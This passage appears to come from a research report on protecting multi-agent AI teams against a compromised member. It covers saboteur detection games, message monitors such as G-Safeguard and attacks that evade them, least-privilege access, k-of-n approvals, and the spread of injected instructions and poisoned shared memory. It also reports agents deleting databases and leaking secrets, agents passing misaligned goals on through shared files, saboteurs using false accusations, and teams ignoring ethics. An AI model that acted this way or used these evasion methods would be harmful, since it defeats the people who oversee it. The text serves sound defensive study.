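Teammates can often identify the member causing trouble, but this repairs little unless they also change what they do. To recover, a team must notice that something is wrong, identify the member responsible, and change something. Suppose the billing team learns of a problem when customers complain that their invoices are a cent short. The fault is in Coder 2's function, but Coder 1's function also gives wrong totals whenever it calls Coder 2's, so the team could blame the wrong coder. Once the team has identified Coder 2, it could have Coder 1 rewrite the faulty function.

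### A kitchen with one bad cook

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied all three steps using a version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to serve as many onion and tomato soups as they could. Player 1 fetched onions, Player 2 fetched tomatoes, Player 3 chopped both and filled the pots, and Player 4 cooked and served. The agents could chat, but the game did not pause while they did.

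In three-quarters of the episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions to misbehave, and did so in about 30% of its relevant actions. There were three kinds of culprit:

- The Reneger agreed to a task in the chat and then did a different one.
- The Misallocator did its own job but also took over other players' tasks.
- The Disruptor left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, where teammates had to fetch them.

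The researchers ran 30 episodes for each combination of three kitchen layouts, four versions of Player 2 (one of them honest) and two prompts for the teammates, for a total of 720 episodes. The table shows the results for the milder prompt, with 90 episodes per row.

| Player 2 | Average soups served | First comment on a problem, in actions | Episodes in which teammates named Player 2 | Episodes in which one message named Player 2 and described the problem |
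|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

The players took longest to notice the Disruptor because each misplaced tomato looks harmless on its own. They can spot a Reneger as soon as they compare its last message with its next action. Ordinary code also helped by checking for signs of trouble, such as idle pots, and prompting an agent to speak up without identifying the problem.

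The naming rates are limited evidence that the players identified the culprit. A message counted if it directed a correction at Player 2, even if it only told Player 2 to bring a tomato slice. The researchers coded messages only in episodes with a culprit, so the rates do not show how often the players would have blamed an honest Player 2.

After teammates first commented on a problem, serving increased most clearly with the Reneger, less reliably with the Misallocator and hardly at all with the Disruptor. The last column of the table has the same order, but the naming rates do not. In 64 of the 90 Disruptor episodes, players repeated the same request without adding information. They could see that tomato slices were missing, but not that Player 2 had put them on the wrong table several steps earlier.

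Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers when one message both names the culprit and describes the problem, because a fast game leaves no time for follow-up questions. Their averages imply that teams with such a message served more soups than teams that only named the culprit, Player 2: 6.4 against 4.8 with the Reneger, 6.4 against 5.9 with the Misallocator, and 5.0 against 4.6 with the Disruptor. This is only a correlation, though, and a team that is already coping well probably also finds it easier to describe the problem.

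### Working around the culprit

Complaints could not change Player 2's behavior, because its hidden instructions determined its actions whatever the others wrote, so any recovery had to come from the honest players. With the Reneger, 48.3% of correction messages announced a change in the speaker's own plans instead of giving Player 2 an order. In one case, a player corrected the false impression left by Player 2's promise by pointing out that the tomatoes were already in the pot, then went to do the serving itself.

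A hijacked agent may ignore complaints in the same way, so this seems a reasonable model of a real team. But the method works only if another member can see the unfinished task and do it. Coder 1 can rewrite an invoice function, but the billing team could not work around the only member with access to the payment system. Working around a culprit also leaves it in place, which a team can tolerate if the culprit is a cook who breaks promises but not if it is a coder who leaks card numbers, because the leaks could continue.

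### What extra vigilance costs

The second prompt told honest players that, when progress fell short, they should name whoever was responsible, describe the problem and give one concrete instruction. Heo and colleagues compared the two prompts in 30 pairs of episodes for each version of Player 2.

| Player 2 | Soups with milder prompt | Soups with stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8.0 | 5.0 |
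| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger prompt helped most against the Disruptor, but it cut the output of teams with no bad member by 37.5%. Players mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. Honest groups in the agreement games also did worse when their instructions mentioned possible traitors.

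On these figures, the stronger prompt adds 2.1 soups when a team has a Disruptor and loses 3.0 when everyone is honest. If all teams were one of these two kinds, the prompt would raise the average score only when more than 59% of them had a Disruptor. The gain is uncertain because in the paper's main results, which cover 90 episodes, teams with a Disruptor averaged 4.7 soups under the milder prompt, almost the same as the 4.8 under the stronger one. The loss is more certain because honest teams averaged 7.4 soups in those results, still well above the 5.0 under the stronger prompt.

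### Knowing the saboteur and still losing the vote

A team can also identify the compromised member correctly but fail to use that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over projects with five open issues, such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent's secret goal was to have every negotiation fail. The same agents played 20 games of up to 15 rounds each. After each game, they scored one another's trustworthiness, and only these scores carried over to the next game.

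By the fifth game, in groups with two honest hard bargainers, honest agents ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. Every game had at least one deal acceptable to all four honest agents. Yet agents that received the scores without advice on how to use them did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores.

The voting rule explains much of this. Four honest agents can pass a deal without the saboteur, but only if all four accept it. Hard bargainers often rejected acceptable deals in the hope of better ones. When agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with trust scores, about 90% of failed games included an acceptable deal that failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. These holdouts had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its rejection made their own vote decisive. Some reasoned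 that the deal would fail whatever they did.

Advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting helped some agents a lot. The table shows results for Grok 4.1 Fast in groups with one hard bargainer, where agents chose their own criteria for trust.

| What the honest agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 45.0% |
| Random scores and advice | 55.5% |
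| Scores from the games without advice, now with advice | 61.5% |
| Trust scores and advice | 68.5% |

The fourth row shows that the agents already had useful scores but failed to act on them. Random scores did not raise agreement significantly, so advice alone was not enough. But advice did not help every model. In groups with two hard bargainers, Gemini agents agreed in 47% of games whether they had no scores, scores alone, or scores with advice.

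Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models partly because they left room for improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents agreed in 94.5% of games without trust scores. Every group contained a saboteur, so the detection rates do not show what would happen in an honest group, where someone still has to rank last and honest hard bargainers would be likely candidates. Under one scoring method, when Gemini agents voted on proposals from agents they distrusted, only 27% to 30% of those votes were on the saboteur's proposals, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers.

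### Finding the culprit from the pattern of messages

Instead of relying on teammates, a team can use a separate program to monitor their messages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe one that runs after each round of discussion:

1. It builds a graph with a node for each agent and a link for each pair that exchanges messages. A text-embedding model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and does the same for the messages on each link.
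2. A graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it, and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised.
3. The program cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so the others no longer receive that agent's messages.

The network learns from recorded discussions in which the researchers labelled the compromised agents, so it can use both what an agent writes and how that fits with the messages the agent received.

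In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents answering commonsense questions, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 29% to 46% after three more rounds without the monitor G-Safeguard, and ended at 27.5% with it. The monitor stopped the spread but did little to correct existing errors. Trained on teams of eight, it also worked in a team of 80, where it reduced the final share from 23% to 2%. But when attackers tampered with the tools of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, more agents ended up misbehaving with the monitor than without it in all four topologies tested.

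G-Safeguard does much worse on attacks missing from its training data. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a monitor gave a compromised agent a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Chance would give 50%. For attacks that planted false memories, G-Safeguard scored 94% to 96% after training on that kind of attack, but only 60% to 64% after training on malicious prompts. The paper's own monitor, also called BlindGuard, learns from normal discussions and artificially distorted copies of them, and it scored 73% to 79%.

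Attackers can also make their messages look normal. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested G-Safeguard against such attacks. When agents worked in fixed rounds, it caught about 80% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 20% to 26% of honest ones. When agents worked at their own pace, it caught about half of the compromised agents and flagged almost half of the honest ones, which is barely better than chance. A detector that reads the model's internal activity caught at least 92% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest ones in both settings. However, it needs access to the model's internals, and the paper leaves attackers that adapt to the detector for future work.

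Honest mistakes are hard to trace too. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on errors by agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. On the same scale, G-Safeguard, trained on fully labelled data, scored 83%, while language models that judged the records without examples scored 54% to 60%. When one error led to others, detectors tended to miss the first error more often than isolated errors and to catch the ones in the middle more easily. A monitor may therefore flag Coder 1 instead of Coder 2.

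### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with good test results can be wrong most of the time if compromised members are rare. Suppose 1 team in 100 has a bad member, and a detector catches 90% of these teams but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 teams, 100 have a bad member and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean teams. The share of alarms that are right is

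$$\frac{90}{90+495}\approx15\%.$$

Tests of detectors can hide this problem because they include so many compromised agents. Miao and colleagues put exactly three in every team and had each monitor flag the three most suspicious agents. In a team with no compromised agents, this rule would always flag three honest ones.

Frequent checks also add false alarms. If the detector checks clean teams after each of ten rounds, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it flags about 40% of them at least once. A second check of the flagged teams helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same accuracy, it would confirm 81 of the 90 flagged teams that are bad and about 25 of the 495 that are clean, so about 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

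The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. With 5.5 false alarms for every true one, excluding a member after each alarm makes sense only if keeping a saboteur does more than 5.5 times as much harm as losing an honest member. This assumes that every true alarm names the saboteur. A less disruptive response, such as holding a release while someone checks the work, makes sense even when an alarm is much less likely to be true.

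### Wrongful exclusion and false accusations

Excluding a member hurts the team when nobody else can do its job. Xu and colleagues tested a team of five specialists, each responsible for one stage of answering a question. When G-Safeguard isolated the agents it flagged, the share of tasks that ended with any final output, right or wrong, fell from 96% to 68%.

Excluding the wrong member can also remove a protection the team relies on. If a team of four excludes an honest member instead of the liar, three members remain, including the liar, and unsigned messages can no longer guarantee agreement.

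A compromised member therefore has good reason to accuse others. A team that expects at most f compromised members can require accusations from f + 1 different members before it excludes anyone, so a lone liar cannot remove a colleague. But the liar may persuade an honest member to join in, especially if it has built up trust. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had GPT-5.1 agents play repeated rounds of Avalon, a game in which hidden saboteurs try to spoil their team's missions. Saboteurs let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games when the agents had more time to reason, and in 27 of 76 when they had little. In a separate series of games, players with good reputations got 46% more places on missions. A trusted saboteur would probably also be a more convincing accuser, although Ellawela did not test this.

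An accusation can do damage even if nobody is excluded. It takes up the accused agent's time, as in the kitchen, and may lead an honest agent to accept the blame and spoil its own work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that language-model agents damage correct work when falsely accused of an error. In its test scenarios, the agent can't access the evidence that would clear it, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

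A saboteur could use this to plant a defect without writing any code. If Coder 2 falsely told Coder 1 that Coder 1's function rounded the wrong way, Coder 1 might introduce the error itself and would be recorded as the source. The planner can guard against this by having the tester run the function on an invoice with a known total before anyone changes the code.

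## What limits harm when a member acts alone or corrupts others?

The harm one member can do alone depends mainly on what it can access and whether the team can undo its actions. Votes and trust weights protect only the decisions made using them. If Coder 2 in the billing team can delete the customer database on its own, the other three members cannot restore it by disagreeing.

### One member's access sets the size of the loss

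The coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Another agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show, according to Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026). That agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Adding more agents would have prevented these losses only if the deletions had required their approval.

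Leaks work the same way and are harder to repair. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% of agents overwrote or altered files, 39% deleted them and 17% leaked secrets. Among the losses where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% were at least partly permanent. People probably report serious losses more often than minor ones, so these figures don't show how often agents do lasting damage.

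Access limits also reduce the risk that comes with each added member. If each member independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, as assumed earlier, the chance that a compromised member can read customers' card numbers is 23% when five members have access, but 5% when only one does.

### Limiting what each member can reach

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recommends least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. It notes that agents typically have access to every tool, whether or not the task calls for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the principle into five limits:

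- which tools an agent can see;
- whether the current step requires the tool;
- which files, recipients or amounts the agent may use it on;
- how much data the tool returns;
- how much authority the agent can pass to another agent.

Coder 2 needs to edit one function and read some made-up invoices. Without access to card numbers or the live database, it could not leak or delete customer data, though it could still plant a rounding error.

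Agents don't reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. In 56 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because the instruction had dropped out of its context during a long session. Restrictions in the agent's own software often failed too. An agent that could not delete a file with one tool could sometimes delete it with another. It is therefore better to enforce limits in the file system or database, which can block a deletion however the agent attempts it.

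A member's reach also includes what it can get others to do, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out. If the planner can run database commands and usually does what the coders ask, taking away Coder 2's own database access does little to limit Coder 2's reach.

### Separate workspaces and reversible changes

With separate workspaces, each coder edits its own copy of the code, and the planner moves only tested functions into the release. A defect that passes the tests still reaches the release, but Coder 2 can no longer overwrite Coder 1's work.

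Workspaces that look separate may still share files, accounts or databases. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined 14 deployments of coding, browser and other agents. In one, scoring runs saved their results under different names, but in a shared workspace where one run could overwrite another's files. In another, agents had separate browser sessions but used the same accounts and application database.

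Where separation fails, the team may still be able to undo the damage. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that takes snapshots as an agent works and holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. A compromised member would have no reason to undo its own damage, so protection against it comes from the user's review and from snapshots it cannot delete.

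Frequent snapshots can add little running time. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saved the agent's state after every tool call and added 1% to running time in nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. But restoring a snapshot cannot unsend an email or take back a password that an outsider has seen. *Parallax* (2026) therefore recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

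### How many members should approve a dangerous action?

A team can require k of its n members to approve a dangerous action before a tool carries it out. Suppose one member is compromised and the honest members judge every request correctly.

- The compromised member can force an action only if its own approval is enough, so it cannot do so when k > 1.
- It can block an action only if the other n − 1 members are too few to approve it, so it cannot do so when n − 1 ≥ k.

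Both conditions hold when k is at least 2 and at most n − 1. This requires at least three approvers, so the smallest rule that works is two of three.

| Approvals required | Can one bad member force an action? | Can it block one? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Yes | No |
| 2 of 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 of 3 | No | No |
| 3 of 3 | No | Yes |
| 3 of 4 | No | No |

With f compromised members, the same reasoning gives f < k ≤ n − f, so the team needs at least 2f + 1 approvers. It doesn't need the 3f + 1 members that Byzantine agreement requires, because a single trusted counter tallies the approvals, as the payment system did with the coders' answers.

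*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires a minimum number of approvals from a diverse group of evaluators, sets stricter thresholds for riskier changes, and gives certain evaluators a veto. A compromised member with a veto can block every action the veto covers, so vetoes suit actions that the team can safely postpone.

The tool has to check approvals itself, because the agent requesting an action may not. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents received false claims with invalid approvals. Agents running on Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. A program that checked the signatures blocked all of these requests. In another test, the program could accept a false claim if enough compromised members had signed it, because valid signatures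 do not make a claim true.

An approval also has to match what the agent does. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, reviewed 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that followed, and in the other five it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) presents a defence for robots in which each signature covers the exact action, the current state, an expiry time and a counter that prevents reuse. The paper proves that an attacker with too few signers has a negligible chance of getting a high-risk action approved if the signature scheme is secure.

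### Delay, mistakes and shared sources

Joint approval takes time. Suppose approvers respond independently after random delays that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes. A single designated approver takes 10 minutes on average, getting approval from any two of three takes 8.3, and getting it from all three takes 18.3. A compromised member that never answers raises the two-of-three average to 15 minutes but cannot stop the action. The extra reviewing may be a larger burden than the delay, because three members review each request instead of one.

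Honest approvers also make mistakes. Suppose each wrongly approves a harmful request 10% of the time, independently of the others. If a request needs two of three approvals and the compromised member supplies one, a mistake by either honest approver is enough, so 19% of that member's harmful requests get through. A single honest approver would let through only 10%, just as a single honest voter did better than three voters with one liar. If a request needs three of four approvals, at least two of the three honest approvers must err, and the figure falls to 2.8%.

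That improvement can disappear if the approvers share a model or read the same false report. If they always err together, requiring three of four approvals lets through 10% of harmful requests, and far more if the report is convincing. The planner, the tester and Coder 1 are not independent approvers if they all judge a payment by Coder 2's summary of the invoice. At least some of them should check the invoice itself.

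Approvers who receive too many requests may stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but Zhong and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead users to approve everything blindly. Joint approval is therefore more practical for rare, irreversible actions than for every file edit.

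### How one compromised member becomes several

Under a two-of-three rule, Coder 2 needs to win over only one colleague to force an action. A message is enough if the colleague treats it as an instruction. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this threat to *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), which showed that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation by Gu and colleagues (2024) of this kind of spread among up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs.

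Jing and colleagues recommend treating a teammate's message as a limited contribution with no authority of its own. In the billing team, the tester would accept code from the coders but take instructions only from the owner.

A false claim can spread through a team even if it contains no instructions. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of six agent frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some teams with reviewers. In chains, the claim advanced one member at a time. In meshes, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly everyone within three steps. In stars, it reached all the workers at once after the hub accepted it, but when it started with a worker, it reached only 10% to 16% of the team.

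Xie and colleagues model the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection:

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j\big(1-\beta s_j(t)\big)\Big].$$

Here s_i(t) is the probability that member i relies on the claim in round t, and the product covers every member j that writes to i. The chance that one such member passes the claim on in a round is β, and the chance that a member drops it is δ. While few members rely on the claim, it spreads if

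$$\beta\rho>\delta,$$

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its links reinforce one another. For n fully connected members, ρ = n − 1. The values fitted to the mesh were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In a fully connected team of five, βρ would then be 1.48, about 60 times δ, so making every member half as credulous would not stop the spread. The test is less useful for a one-way chain. There ρ = 0, so it never predicts growth, but each member can still pass the claim to the next.

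Dense links did much less harm in another test. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five identical agents that predicted people's income, reoffending or return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with sexist ones and counted how many later decisions changed. With Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, few decisions changed in fully connected and mesh teams until four of the five agents had given a biased answer, and even then only 10% to 12% changed. A single biased answer from the first agent in a chain changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, and one from the centre of a star changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions.

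The difference probably depends on what members can check. Chataigner and colleagues gave every agent the full case, and in the dense teams each agent answered alone before reading the others, so more links mostly brought in more honest opinions. Xie and colleagues' agents may have had no way to check a notice about a data source, so each link was another chance to be misled. Chataigner and colleagues also replaced each agent's answer only once and then let the agent answer normally, so a member that kept repeating the bias could have done more damage.

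One defence is to check claims as they pass between members. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into separate claims, checks each against a record of confirmed claims, and blocks any that contradict the record. It kept a false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### Shared memory outlasts its author

A message usually reaches its readers soon after it is sent, but an entry in shared memory can mislead members that join much later. Suppose Coder 2 falsely records that the tax office requires totals to be rounded down. The team then replaces Coder 2, and a month later Coder 1 reads the note and follows it.

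According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), harmful content spreads more easily when agents share memory than when each has its own. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that agents prompted with misaligned goals could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. Limits on memory therefore need to cover every place where one member can write and another can read.

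Filtering the entries is not enough either. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), memories derived from toxic messages still affected later agents after a classifier had rated those memories clean. Jing and colleagues suggest dividing memory between members and recording where each entry came from. If the billing team knew which notes came from Coder 2, it could delete them when it replaced Coder 2. It would also have to find anything other members had based on those notes, which could be difficult because a summary may not preserve the record of its sources. Jing and colleagues list recovering shared memory among the problems that have been studied less systematically.

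### When a team does harm without a compromised member

All these protections assume that the other members are sound. Two studies of ordinary cooperative teams cast doubt on that assumption.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on ten consulting projects and two software projects. Each project set a business goal against an ethical one. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting projects, ethics meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and the teams' proposals scored 2.92 points lower than the single agents' on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded.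 Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

Transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split the work, and members with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, stopped considering ethics. Colleagues ignored emails from members who raised concerns and then stopped writing to them. In one software project, one member planned an evaluation that rewarded misinformation, and a colleague who had written a more balanced algorithm approved the plan without comment.

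The gap depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting projects and one software project but did not shrink on the other software project. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the two GPT models they tested.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, examined the causes and tested remedies, using five Claude models. In one task, a project manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 27 would cost at least

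$$\frac{27\times4000+73\times500}{100}=1445$$

dollars per patient. The team could not meet both goals and had to choose.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With Opus 4.1, the gap was 5 points. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good safety score for a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

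Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, and how much of that gain these three behaviours statistically explained.

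| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work. It seems to have made coders more cautious without making them test more. Reviews by colleagues or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety.

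The 84% is a correlation. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Using the lead and document together was still the most reliable remedy on that task, but it left teams on Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind a single agent.

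Nobody had planted a faulty or hostile member in these teams (f = 0), so a rule that limits the number of compromised members would not have helped. The two-of-three rule, for instance, works only if honest approvers refuse harmful actions. If each approver assumes that someone else has checked for harm, all three may approve. Someone must therefore be assigned to check the whole result.

That job creates a new risk because a hijacked safety lead could change any file. Limiting the lead to approving or rejecting work would be safer, but in Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, reviewers with roughly that power did not reliably help. Those reviewers judged one subtask at a time, so a lead that could hold back the finished product might do better. Neither study of ordinary teams shows how a safety lead would handle a deliberate saboteur.
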